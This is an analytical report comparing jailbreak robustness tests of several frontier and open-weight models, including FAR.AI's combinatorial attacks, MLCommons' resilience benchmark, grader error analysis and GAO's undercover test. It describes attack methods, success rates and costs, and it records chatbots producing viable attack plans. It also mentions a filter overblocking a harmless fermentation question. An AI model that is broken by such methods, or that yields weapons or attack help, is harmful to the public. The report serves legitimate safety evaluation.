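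These blocks combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. FAR.AI's software assembled 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer designed 500 more from the blocks that tend to work. Each set used the 23 request-carrying blocks about equally often, so the expert could not produce 500 versions of one favourite. The expert didn't tailor the attacks to any particular model.

All the attacks were static. Even the follow-up messages stayed the same whatever the model had replied.

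### The requests and the three stages

FAR.AI wrote 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half state a harmful purpose, and the rest are technical questions with no stated purpose, chosen because they have little legitimate use. Two outside experts reviewed each technical question and agreed less about those on chemistry and explosives, where the same procedure may have an industrial use.

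FAR.AI asked each model to label the requests as harmful or safe, because answering a request that a model classified as safe would not show that its safeguards had failed. Grok 4.5 labelled as harmful or blocked 359 of the 360 requests, and the other three models did so for all 360.

Running every attack on every request would have been expensive, so FAR.AI narrowed them down in three stages, separately for each model and field:

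1. It tried each attack on eight requests and kept those that succeeded on at least four.
2. It tried the remaining attacks on 24 new requests and kept those that succeeded on at least half.
3. It tried the survivors on all 72 requests in the field and called an attack universal if it succeeded on at least 75%, or 54 requests.

"Universal" therefore applies to a single field. This is a reasonable definition, because a person planning a cyberattack has little use for a jailbreak that also works on nuclear questions. However, the cutoff excludes attacks that could still be dangerous, such as one that worked on 70% of requests in all five fields.

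### What the graders missed

Three automated graders, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini, scored each answer. They judged how fully it complied, whether it addressed the actual request, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. An answer had to pass all three to count as a success.

Members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 answers by hand. The graders wrongly flagged 2.3% of the attacks the team labelled unsuccessful and missed 23.6% of those it labelled successful. Those rates were 2.9% and 28.5% before the team rechecked the 84 answers where its labels and the graders' disagreed. The team didn't recheck the answers where they agreed, so the recheck could only improve the graders' results.

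With these error rates, an attack that truly succeeds on a share t of requests would have a measured success rate of about

0.764t + 0.023(1 − t)

Reaching 75% would require t to be about 98%. If the errors are spread evenly, FAR.AI counted only attacks that almost always worked, and its totals are too low.

In biology the graders missed a third of the successes, so an attack that always worked might score only 67% and not qualify as universal. The misses can't be spread that evenly, because the same graders found ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. But finding none in biology is still weaker evidence than finding none in cyber, where the graders missed 11% of the successes.

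Random false alarms can't explain the jailbreaks FAR.AI found. Even in chemistry, where false alarms were most common at 7.6%, they would produce about five or six apparent successes in 72 attempts, far fewer than the 54 observed. An attack that consistently fooled the graders could still have been wrongly counted as a jailbreak, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks for two other models using the same graders.

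### Hundreds of jailbreaks for two models and none for the others

The table counts attacks that were universal in at least one field.

| Model | Random attacks, out of 1,000 | Expert attacks, out of 500 | Average cost per jailbreak found at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found (estimated at over $14,200) |
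| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found (estimated at over $14,200) |

Expert design raised the attack success rate from 6.3% to 77% for Grok and from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini. The two searches together produced 448 jailbreaks for Grok and 249 for Gemini, but these totals depend on how many attacks of each kind FAR.AI ran.

The random and expert attacks succeeded in largely the same fields. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than discovering new ones. A developer could therefore find many of its model's weak points by running cheap random combinations, without hiring an expert.

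The zeros for Fable 5 and Sol are good evidence that both models are harder to break with these methods, but they don't show that no universal jailbreak exists. Zero successes in 1,000 random attacks is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. With more than 100 million possible combinations, a 0.3% rate would mean at least 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The expert's 500 failures make such a large number less likely but can't rule it out.

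Neither Grok 4.5 nor Gemini had a universal jailbreak in biology. But *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch announcement, claims that $58 was enough to develop an attack that got harmful information from Grok in every field tested. The full results don't support this, because $58 is the average cost of finding an attack that is universal in at least one field.

### How much a jailbreak costs

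FAR.AI calculated the headline cost for each of the two models it broke by dividing what it spent on the random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. This implies that it spent about $3,650 in total on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. In cyber alone, the average for Grok was $24 per universal jailbreak.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also estimate what it would cost to find the first. Their imagined attacker picks attacks at random and tries each on eight requests. If at least half succeed, the attacker continues up to 103 requests, and stops on finding an attack that meets the 75% standard. With 103 requests, an attack that truly works 85% of the time has about an 80% chance of passing, while one at exactly 75% has about a 5% chance. The estimated cost is

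c × [8 + 95s] × (N ÷ W) × R

- c is the price of one request
- s is the share of attacks that pass the first test
- N is the number of attacks in the pool
- W is the expected number that would pass both tests
- R is a correction for successful attacks that resemble one another

| Field | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.5, no first test | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $719 | $307 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $838 | $393 |
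| Explosives | $164 | $925 | $316 |
| Cyber | $206 | $954 | $581 |
| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

The third column shows the cost to an attacker who tries every attack on 103 requests. Testing the attacks on eight requests first cuts the cost for Grok by a factor of 4.6 to 7, because the attacker spends less on attacks that don't work.

The estimate for cyber is $206, although FAR.AI's average was $24. The model attacker pays for a stricter test, and R raises the price if many of the successful attacks are variations on the same idea. The correction for similarity is questionable for the attacker FAR.AI describes, because someone drawing at random from a pool with 50 successful attacks will find one just as soon whether or not the 50 are alike. Similarity matters more to a developer, who might be able to block all 50 with one fix.

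The $14,200 is a statistical lower bound on cost for cases in which FAR.AI found no successes. The formula would otherwise give an infinite cost, so FAR.AI replaces W with about 3, the highest expected number of successes compatible with finding none, at 95% confidence. It reports the same $14,200 for four models with different prices, and for attackers who do and don't use the first test. Its formula should give different amounts for these cases, so the figure is best treated as a rough common lower bound.

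FAR.AI's claim that costs varied "over a hundredfold" comes from comparing this floor with the $58 average. Comparing the floor with the model attacker's cost for Grok instead gives a ratio of 139 in chemistry and 69 in cyber. The order of the models matters more than the exact ratio, and it stayed the same under every setting FAR.AI tried. All these prices assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software.

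### Whether both results can be right

A low average success rate can hide many attacks that work very well. Suppose that the 63 universal jailbreaks from the random search each succeeded on 75% of requests in one field of five, and that every other attempt failed. The average success rate would be

63 ÷ 1,000 × 0.75 × 1/5 ≈ 0.95%

That is close to SpaceXAI's 0.73%. If FAR.AI had found nothing else, the two results would be compatible. SpaceXAI would have measured the average success of many attacks, and FAR.AI would have looked for the best ones.

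But many other attempts succeeded too. The cost estimates provide a way to calculate a minimum for the average. In chemistry, the cost with the first test is 102/719 of the cost without it. Almost any attack good enough to be universal would pass the first test, so the difference comes almost entirely from the number of requests the attacker sends:

(8 + 95s) ÷ 103 = 102 ÷ 719, so s ≈ 7%

About 7% of the attacks in the cost model therefore pass the first test in chemistry. The same calculation gives 9% for radiological and nuclear requests, 11% for explosives and 15% for cyber. An attack passes only if it succeeds on at least four of eight requests, so the average success rate in each field must be at least half the share of attacks that pass. If biology counts as zero, the average over the five fields is at least 4.2%, nearly six times SpaceXAI's figure.

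The expert's attacks leave an even larger gap. Making the same cautious assumptions as for the random attacks, 385 universal jailbreaks out of 500 give an average of at least

385 ÷ 500 × 0.75 × 1/5 ≈ 11.6%

This is about 16 times SpaceXAI's rate. The 11.6% figure is an average, so the gap can't come from comparing an average with a worst case.

### What could explain the remaining gap

The two sides largely agree about how Grok handles plain requests, but disagree about what happens once someone adds a jailbreak. FAR.AI sent each of its 360 requests to Grok ten times without a jailbreak, and 15 got a harmful answer at least once. Grok did worst on technical questions about radiological and nuclear weapons, where 7 of 36 requests got a harmful answer at least once. If every attempt had the same independent chance of getting one, that chance was about 2.1%, the same as the failure rate SpaceXAI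 reports for this subject. The exact match is partly luck, since the requests and graders differed, but FAR.AI's requests don't seem to have been unusually likely to get harmful answers.

SpaceXAI may have used requests on many more subjects. If a sixth of its requests fell into FAR.AI's five fields, and Grok refused all the others, an average attack success rate of 4.2% in those fields would give an overall rate of 0.7%. If the attacks were as good as the expert's, only about 6% of the requests could have fallen into those fields. Either share is possible, but both require Grok to have refused every request on other subjects even when attacked. That seems unlikely, because it answered 1.1% of general requests without any attack.

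SpaceXAI's attacks may also have been weaker. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, says in the Cognitive Revolution podcast interview *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that almost none of the techniques work alone and that they become effective when combined. If SpaceXAI mostly tested known jailbreaks one at a time, it would have missed most of what FAR.AI found. Weaker attacks would also be consistent with the attacks lowering the answer rate.

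Another possibility is that SpaceXAI ran its jailbreak test with filters that FAR.AI didn't face. FAR.AI did face some of the company's filters. When it sent requests without a jailbreak, SpaceXAI's interface blocked more than 80% of those about biology and 39% of those about chemistry before Grok could answer, but none about explosives or cyber. According to the card, Grok 4.5 "may be augmented" with filters, including controls on cyber requests, so it's unclear whether every customer gets them.

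FAR.AI tested Grok 4.5 through the developer interface, which is less of a limitation here than in the dispute over Claude and voting questions. When the card came out, SpaceXAI had not yet added the model to its consumer apps, and customers used it through this interface, coding tools, office software and other companies' services. FAR.AI ran its tests in the week of 13 July, so neither side was measuring an old version.

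SpaceXAI most likely tested weaker attacks on a broader set of requests, so it may have calculated its 0.73% correctly. But its conclusion that Grok 4.5 "stays robust" under intense attack does not hold for chemical, nuclear, explosives or cyber requests. FAR.AI broke the model with fixed attacks made mostly from public techniques, and 77% of the expert's attempts were universal in at least one field.

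### Why biology was different

FAR.AI's results support SpaceXAI in biology, where the expert's attacks included ten universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four fields, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

Google's interface similarly blocked nearly all plain biology requests and almost no other requests, and every universal jailbreak for Gemini was outside biology. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that developers started with biology because their voluntary commitments focused on it, and that safeguards take about a year to develop. He also thinks the line between safe and dangerous questions is clearer in biology than in chemistry, where manufacturing knowledge has many legitimate uses.

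Anthropic's interface blocked all 360 plain requests before Fable 5 could answer, which helps explain its perfect result. This kind of filter can also catch harmless questions. Gleave says that when he asked Fable 5 how sake is fermented, it classified the question as biology and passed him to a less capable model. FAR.AI doesn't measure how often models refuse harmless requests, so a model that refused to discuss chemistry at all could top its ranking.

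A model can also do well without heavy filtering. OpenAI's interface blocked only about 1% of plain chemistry requests before GPT-5.6 Sol could answer, yet FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Sol in that field.

### Adaptive attacks and wrong answers

The biggest gap in FAR.AI's test is adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues left out because running a separate search against each model for every request would have cost too much. They note that such attacks can be especially effective against the most robust models, so the test probably overstates the robustness of Fable 5 and Sol more than that of Grok, which already failed against simpler methods.

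Other evidence suggests that determined experts can break the two stronger companies' defences. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes how his team found attacks on GPT-5 and on Anthropic's filters and worked with both companies to fix them. These were earlier systems, but according to the notes from Gleave's interview, a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. OpenAI had also fixed weaknesses that FAR.AI found in GPT-5 before its release. Its later models may therefore have had some protection against the methods this team favours, although most components of those methods were public.

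FAR.AI checked whether answers were detailed and relevant but not whether they were correct. Some jailbreaks make a model less accurate. Cognitive Revolution cites one study in which accuracy fell by up to 92%, and newer work from Anthropic in which the effect almost disappeared in recent models. If Grok's answers contained serious errors, FAR.AI's counts would overstate how useful they are to a criminal. Such errors wouldn't explain the gap between those counts and SpaceXAI's figure, since SpaceXAI doesn't describe checking for correctness either.

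### The companies' responses and the Minimal Standard

FAR.AI sent the companies an unredacted report before publication. Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, did not dispute the counts but objected that the results were not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. This is a fair criticism of the figure of 231, which counts every universal jailbreak equally. But each one worked on at least 54 requests about weapons or cyberattacks, so it would be hard to dismiss them all as minor.

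Anthropic credited its results to sustained investment in safeguards. OpenAI and SpaceXAI did not respond to a reporter's request for comment, so SpaceXAI has not publicly explained the difference between the two tests.

Gleave says that when his team reports a serious universal jailbreak, one developer treats it as a top priority and another replies that fixing it is "not on our roadmap". He doesn't name either developer.

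FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards with its results. It requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards so that no known or easily found combination of the building blocks reliably gets harmful help in the five fields. A model can pass and still be insecure, but a failure shows that its developer has left out defences that competitors already use.

Timm and colleagues recommend several layers of defence, including monitors that read a model's reasoning before it answers. Gleave considers these monitors especially promising because a jailbroken model still tends to mention the harmful goal in its reasoning. A monitor may therefore catch a request that was disguised to get past an input filter.

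*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* criticises developers for usually comparing a new model's safeguards with those of its predecessor, which shows whether the model has improved but not whether it is secure. A common test avoids this problem but gives developers an incentive to train against the published building blocks. FAR.AI plans to update its attacks as defences change.

### Later versions of Grok

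SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) followed on 12 August. Five days later, the company corrected some of the card's results, including those for hacking and self-harm requests. The list of corrections doesn't include the jailbreak test, in which Grok 4.6 reportedly complied with 0.04% of harmful requests, about an eighteenth of Grok 4.5's rate.

An average that low could still include universal jailbreaks. If one attack in 1,000 succeeded on 75% of requests in only one of five fields, it would add just 0.015 percentage points to the average, so two such attacks in every 1,000 would fit within 0.04%. If SpaceXAI's attacks were as weak as they appear to have been for Grok 4.5, the true number could be much higher.

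F5, which sells AI protection, ranks the later Grok 4.7 third for security in its *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, with a score of 93.31, just ahead of Claude Opus 5 at 93.05. Grok may have improved a lot since July, or F5's test may be easier than FAR.AI's. Running FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks on Grok 4.7 would help show which explanation is right.

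## Two outside tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro that disagree

SpaceXAI published a jailbreak figure that FAR.AI could dispute, but DeepSeek published none for V4-Pro, the open-weight model it released on 24 April 2026. Two outside tests of the model then gave opposite results. FAR.AI found that V4-Pro refused every plain harmful request but answered nearly all of them under attack. In the MLCommons benchmark, V4-Pro gave unsafe answers less often under attack than without one, a result called a negative resilience gap.

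### What DeepSeek published about V4

DeepSeek reported detailed safety results for R1, though only after its launch. For V4, it released a model card (DeepSeek, 2026) and a technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The report covers the model's design, training and scores in subjects such as mathematics, coding and Chinese writing. It includes no refusal rates or jailbreak tests, and its discussion of limitations doesn't mention misuse. The card has eight pages on architecture, licensing and training data but doesn't mention any filter like the risk control system DeepSeek built for R1.

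The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to three companies, and DeepSeek was one of them.

CAISI, a US government body, also tested V4-Pro, but only for capability and cost. It judged the model to be about eight months behind the leading American ones, while on DeepSeek's own benchmarks it matched models only two months old. To check its setup, CAISI reproduced DeepSeek's result on one benchmark, so the disagreement seems to come from the choice of benchmarks.

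### FAR.AI's three attacks

FAR.AI published *Security Stress Test* on 11 May 2026. The test used requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. V4-Pro refused all of them when FAR.AI asked plainly. The team then tried three attacks on the model through DeepSeek's official API.

| Attack | Success rate | Attacker's time | What the attacker must control |
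|---|---|---|---|
| Public jailbreak written for DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 15 minutes | User's message |
| False claim of authority | 99.6% | 45 minutes | User's message and system prompt |
| Words placed at the start of the model's reply | 99.6% | 150 minutes | User's message, system prompt and start of the reply |

The public jailbreak is the most embarrassing of the three attacks for DeepSeek because someone had shared it on social media when V3.2 was current, and it worked unchanged on the new model. All three would easily exceed the 75% threshold for a universal jailbreak that Timm and colleagues used in FAR.AI's July test.

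FAR.AI doesn't give the number of requests or name the grader, but its percentages would fit 50 requests in each of five subjects. One failure in 50 gives 98%, the lowest rate FAR.AI reports for any subject, and one failure in all 250 gives its 99.6% figure. If so, the perfect record on plain requests is compatible, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of up to about 1.5%.

FAR.AI also found that the jailbroken model kept nearly all its ability in biology, chemistry and coding. This makes it less likely that V4-Pro was agreeing to help and then writing nonsense.

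### The MLCommons benchmark

Maple and colleagues tested V4-Pro and seven other open-weight systems on 264 requests, 24 per hazard. To choose the requests, they ran about 12,000 public test requests on twelve systems and kept those that got an unsafe answer from at least two. They then favoured requests that most systems had handled safely, and two reviewers picked the final set.

The team implemented twelve known attacks and dropped one from the analysis because of a problem with the grader. For each attack they chose the settings that worked best on three other models, including DeepSeek-R1. They keep the attacks secret so that developers can't train against them.

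Across all eight systems, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65% under attack.

| Hazard | Resilience gap, in points | Unsafe, plain | Unsafe, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 15.11 | 1.56% | 16.67% |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 14.20 | 3.65% | 17.85% |
| Non-violent crimes | 11.59 | 8.85% | 20.45% |
| Sex-related crimes | 9.58 | 7.29% | 16.87% |
| Child sexual exploitation | 9.57 | 5.21% | 14.78% |
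| Intellectual property | 8.60 | 14.06% | 22.66% |
| Defamation | 8.29 | 11.46% | 19.74% |
| Hate | 4.08 | 17.71% | 21.79% |
| Privacy | 2.89 | 17.71% | 20.60% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 1.99 | 14.06% | 16.05% |
| Sexual content | −2.64 | 20.31% | 17.67% |

The plain rates are all multiples of 1/192, so each of the eight systems apparently answered each hazard's 24 plain requests once. V4-Pro's own plain rate would then come from 264 answers. At a rate of around 11%, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, so chance alone could turn a small positive gap into a small negative one.

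Three systems had negative gaps: V4-Pro, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. The three smallest systems had an average gap of about 21 points. That is close to the 19.8-point average for text models in the October 2025 version of the benchmark, in which MLCommons introduced the resilience gap.

### The two designs side by side

| | FAR.AI | MLCommons |
|---|---|---|
| Subjects | Weapons, cyberattacks, terrorism | Eleven hazards |
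| Requests | Not given, perhaps 250 | 264 |
| Attacks | Three | Twelve, of which eleven analysed |
| Choice of attacks | Three that worked on V4-Pro | Same set for every system, with settings tuned on other models |
| Form | Fixed text, apparently one message | One message |
| Attacker controls | User's message, and for two attacks more | User's message only |
| Access | DeepSeek's own API | Together AI, a hosting company |
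| Grader | Not given | Several models, checked against human labels |
| What counts as harmful | Not defined | Endorsing harmful conduct, treating it as routine, or giving usable help |
| Headline result | Each attack's success rate | Average over the attacks |

FAR.AI tested the April version of V4-Pro, and MLCommons probably did too, because it consulted Together AI's catalogue on 22 July, so version differences probably don't explain the disagreement. DeepSeek (2026) released the final version in August under the same API name. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, distinguishes its weights from those released in April. Anyone who repeats FAR.AI's test through the API today will therefore get a different model.

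The difference in hosting doesn't explain the disagreement either. FAR.AI tested the model through DeepSeek's own service and MLCommons didn't, so any filters DeepSeek runs there should have made FAR.AI's attack success rates lower than MLCommons's.

### The disagreement about plain requests

The two tests give different results for V4-Pro even without an attack. FAR.AI counted no harmful answers to plain requests. MLCommons must have counted some, because its negative gap means the unsafe rate fell under attack, and a rate of zero can't fall.

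The choice of subjects could explain this. MLCommons's weapons category is the closest to FAR.AI's requests, and in that category the eight systems together gave only 7 unsafe answers out of 192. V4-Pro may have given none of them. Its plain failures could have come from sexual content, hate or privacy, where the systems failed about 18% to 20% of the time. V4-Pro could then have become much less safe on weapons under attack, as the eight systems did on average, and still have had a negative gap overall.

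MLCommons could confirm this from its records, but it withholds each system's results by hazard. Maple and colleagues say they can't yet give margins of error that include the grader's mistakes. They also criticise tests like FAR.AI's leaderboard for leaving out hazards such as hate and self-harm, which matter for a general-purpose chatbot. This criticism is fair, but a single average over eleven hazards can hide a severe weakness in one of them.

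### The disagreement about attacks

Two of FAR.AI's attacks need more control than MLCommons allows its attacker. The public jailbreak would have been eligible for the MLCommons test, because it needs only the user's message and MLCommons draws on practitioner reports and community submissions as well as academic papers.

MLCommons probably didn't include it, or anything as effective against V4-Pro. One attack out of eleven that always worked would by itself add 100 ÷ 11, or about 9 percentage points, to the average unsafe rate. Suppose that V4-Pro's plain rate was 11.08%, the average for the eight systems. For the gap to be negative, the other ten attacks would have to succeed less than this often:

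(11 × 11.08 − 100) ÷ 10 ≈ 2.2%

That would be a surprisingly low rate for ten attacks whose settings MLCommons had tuned to work on other models. More likely, none of the eleven attacks worked nearly as well on V4-Pro as FAR.AI's did.

FAR.AI looked for attacks that would break V4-Pro and doesn't report how many it tried and discarded. Its result shows that V4-Pro is easy to break with the right attack. MLCommons measured how well V4-Pro resists a fixed set of attacks. An attacker who can find the V3.2 jailbreak on social media has no reason to use the other attacks, so FAR.AI's figure is more relevant to serious misuse.

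### Why a model might do better under attack

FAR.AI's results and the benchmark's other scores help in weighing the explanations that Maple and colleagues suggest for negative gaps.

A model may reply harmlessly because it fails to understand a disguised request. This could explain why attacks that encode or distort the text got unsafe answers only 12.0% to 14.9% of the time, compared with 32.8% for attacks that demand the answer in a set structure. But confusion is probably not the main cause of the negative gaps. If it were, the smallest systems should have had them, but their gaps were large and positive. V4-Pro was also the most capable Chinese model CAISI had tested, so it should have been less easily confused than the others.

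The model may instead recognise the form of a known jailbreak, as Grok 4.1 may have done, and refuse even a harmless question written in that form. This explanation is easier to reconcile with FAR.AI's findings, since a model can learn to spot some attacks and miss others. But it would be odd for DeepSeek to have trained V4-Pro against MLCommons's attacks and overlooked a public one aimed at its own previous model.

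Maple and colleagues also mention the possibility that V4-Pro is genuinely robust. FAR.AI's results show that it is not robust in general, although it might resist the particular attacks MLCommons used.

A tester could check whether V4-Pro is recognizing the attacks by putting harmless requests inside them. If V4-Pro refused those too, it would be reacting to the attack format. MLCommons says it may run a test of this kind in future.

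The remaining explanation is that the grader made mistakes. It may have missed harmful content in encoded answers or flagged safe answers to plain requests as harmful.

### What counts as a harmful answer

MLCommons scores each answer from 0 to 2 on two scales. One measures whether the answer makes harmful conduct seem acceptable, and the other whether it gives information that would help someone carry it out. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. An answer that endorses a crime without explaining how to commit it therefore counts as unsafe, as does one that explains how but condemns the crime. For privacy and sexual content, only the second scale applies.

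Some other studies count any answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack, while others count only answers that fully achieve the harmful goal. Maple and colleagues say this is one reason they sometimes couldn't reproduce the success rates in the papers that introduced the attacks.

Test results also depend on which text is graded. The cloud company Ubicloud tested V4-Pro and two other open-weight models and found that their reasoning often contained disallowed material that the visible answer did not. A grader that reads only the answer would pass such a reply, but a user who can see the reasoning would still have the material.

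### Six graders compared with people

*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, September 2026) compared six widely used automated graders on answers that people had already labelled. Five rely on a general-purpose language model, and Mu gave all five the same one so that only their methods differed. The sixth, from HarmBench, has its own trained classifier.

On a mixed set of 400 answers, the best grader was JADES, which splits a harmful request into smaller questions and scores each one. It agreed with people 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for StrongREJECT and 88.3% for HarmBench. JailbreakBench, which asks for a single overall verdict, had the lowest F1 score (a measure that combines missed successes and false alarms), at 81.2%.

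The second set had 330 answers, none of them outright refusals, which makes grading harder. Human graders counted 73 of them as successful jailbreaks. The error counts below are calculated from Mu's percentages.

| Grader | Agreement with people | False alarms | Missed successes | Successes counted | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | – | 73 | 22.1% |
| JADES | 95.2% | 10 | 6 | 77 | 23.3% |
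| StrongREJECT | 93.0% | 15 | 8 | 80 | 24.2% |
| JailbreakBench | 85.5% | 30 | 18 | 85 | 25.8% |

The success rates are closer together than the quality of the graders would suggest, because a grader's errors can cancel out. JailbreakBench misjudged 48 answers, but its 18 misses offset most of its 30 false alarms, so its total was nearly correct. The errors might not cancel on a different set of answers.

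JADES's lead calls for some caution because its creators built the first set of answers. The creators of JailMeter, another of the six graders, built the second. JADES did best on both, which is reassuring, but both sets are small and entirely in English.

Cruder graders can produce far larger differences. Nguyen and colleagues tested attacks that translate requests into less widely spoken languages. The attacks' average success rate was 96.0% when graded by checking for refusal phrases, but 2.7% when graded by a language model following StrongREJECT's instructions. A confused reply in another language contains no English refusal, so the phrase check would count it as a success. *MultiBreak* (2026) shows that two language-model graders can also disagree. According to one, its multi-turn attacks succeeded within ten tries on more than 88% of goals for every model tested, while the other's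 lowest figure was about 78%.

### How grading errors move a rate

The calculation for FAR.AI's July graders works for any grader that misses a share m of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of safe ones. If a share t of the answers is truly harmful, the measured rate is

t × (1 − m) + (1 − t) × f

A grader that misses 10% of harmful answers and flags 5% of safe ones would overstate a low rate of harmful answers and understate a high one. If a model gives harmful answers 2% of the time, the measured rate would be 0.02 × 0.90 + 0.98 × 0.05, or 6.7%, more than triple the true rate. If the true rate is 90%, the measured rate would be 81.5%. JADES shows a mild version of this in Mu's results. It slightly overstated the success rate on the second set, where people counted 22% of answers as successes, and slightly understated it on the first, where they counted about 53%.

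If the grader makes errors at the same rates on plain and attacked requests, the measured resilience gap is

(1 − m − f) × the true gap

If m + f is less than 1, such errors shrink the gap but can't reverse its sign. Grading errors can then turn a positive gap negative only if their rates differ between the two conditions. The invented figures below show how that could happen with 1,000 answers in each condition.

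| | Plain requests | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Truly harmful answers | 50 | 100 |
| Harmful answers the grader misses | 8 | 40 |
| Safe answers the grader flags | 95 | 18 |
| Answers counted as harmful | 137 | 78 |
| Measured rate | 13.7% | 7.8% |

In this example, the attacks doubled the number of harmful answers, raising the true rate by 5 percentage points, but the measured rate fell by 5.9 points. The grader misses many harmful answers under attack because they are encoded. It also flags few of the safe answers under attack, because most are short refusals. Safe answers to plain requests discuss the subject at more length and look more suspicious.

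MLCommons checked its grader against 859 labelled answers to attacks. The grader missed 16.4% of the unsafe answers and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. These error rates can't apply to the whole benchmark, because the grader would then flag at least 37.9% of any model's answers, and the measured average under attack was only 18.65%. The labelled answers were probably harder to judge than typical ones, so the grader's error rates on the full benchmark are unknown.

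The human labels also have limits, because a single person labelled all but the first 40 answers. Nine people labelled those 40 and agreed well on the final verdict, with a reliability score of 0.88. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe rates as precise and say the errors may vary between plain and attacked requests. Grading errors could therefore explain V4-Pro's negative gap, particularly if it is small.

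Ordinary grading errors can't explain FAR.AI's result. The measured rate went from zero to nearly 100%, so the grader can't have been flagging refusals at random or missing many successes. A loose definition of harm is a more serious concern, because a grader that counted every non-refusal as a success could produce the same figures from vague answers. FAR.AI says the answers were highly detailed, but it doesn't publish a human review.

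A small experiment would resolve much of the disagreement. MLCommons could run the public V3.2 jailbreak on its 264 requests, using the April weights, and have people label the answers. If nearly all the answers were harmful, the choice of attacks would explain most of the difference between the two tests. If V4-Pro gave harmful answers about weapons but refused or gave harmless replies on other subjects, the choice of requests would matter more. If people found little useful information even in the answers about weapons, FAR.AI's definition of success would need to be reconsidered.

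## The US government's undercover test of four chatbots

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested four chatbots in spring 2026. Its investigators posed as ordinary customers of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, got all four to help plan an attack, and then asked experts whether the plans were feasible. Most testers never check whether a jailbroken model's answers would be useful to a criminal. GAO released its results on 18 November.

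### How GAO ran the test

Senator Maggie Hassan asked GAO how people could misuse commercial AI. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: an explosive device meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agency chose the four most used platforms as of April 2026 and randomly assigned two to each scenario. It labelled the platforms A to D and didn't disclose which label belonged to which company.

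ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators tested each platform once. A platform that helped with one scenario might have resisted the other for longer, so the results can't be used to rank the companies, even by someone who knows what the letters stand for.

According to the commentator Markus Brinsa in *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (2026), the investigators opened individual accounts under invented identities, posing as people who knew little about AI. They began with prewritten prompts drawn from NIST, the nonprofit research organisation MITRE and academic studies, but these failed on all four platforms. The investigators then improvised, choosing each message based on the last reply, and this worked on all four.

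The testers' static attack, which used prewritten prompts, failed against every product, but their adaptive attack succeeded against all of them. Had they stopped after the prewritten prompts, they would have reported a perfect score for every company. Nasr and colleagues had found the same pattern in defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection.

GAO decided in advance to end each test once the platform had produced potentially feasible information, or after 24 working hours without any. The investigators started with free accounts and later paid for upgraded versions of Claude, Gemini and Grok to get higher usage limits.

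GAO's testers used the consumer products, so they faced whatever system prompts, filters and account monitoring the companies had in place. The companies therefore could not object, as Anthropic did over the voting questions, that testers had reached the model through the developer interface. But the type of account may have affected Grok's results. SpaceXAI told GAO that it has separate moderation policies for registered, paid accounts in the United States, which it reportedly considers less risky than free or foreign ones. Grok might have refused more of the same requests from a free account abroad.

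The invented identities also hid how skilled the testers were. A real beginner may not know the "common safeguard-bypassing techniques" that GAO used, and might take longer or give up. GAO notes that the time needed could vary with the user's experience.

### What the platforms produced

In less than 12 hours, each platform gave GAO information that the agency judged sufficient to plan and carry out an attack. All four suggested a method and a location, and three suggested when to attack. GAO withheld its prompts and the most sensitive parts of the answers.

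To check the information, the investigators then consulted a bomb squad commander and a director at an association of electric companies, visited suggested locations, and looked into whether someone could buy the materials without triggering a report to the authorities. They did not build anything, and GAO acknowledges that safety and lack of time kept it from verifying every step. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) reports that the experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the attack on the grid would have an effect.

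This is much better evidence that the answers were usable than most jailbreak studies offer, including FAR.AI's.

The plans did contain mistakes, such as roads in the wrong place, according to the Associated Press report on the test, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks* (Mascaro, 2026). GAO's investigators found such errors by checking in person, and a careful attacker could do the same, so the errors make the plans less useful but not harmless.

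### Many refusals and one late suspension

GAO's prompts set off safeguards on every platform. The agency lists refusals, removed information and suspended accounts, all of which its investigators got around.

The suspensions look less impressive given their timing. According to Brinsa, only one company suspended an account, and it did so after testing had ended. Two others deleted parts of the chat history the day after testing, and GAO couldn't tell whether these deletions were safeguards or errors. During the tests, refusals seem to have been the main obstacle, and an attacker can respond to a refusal by trying again.

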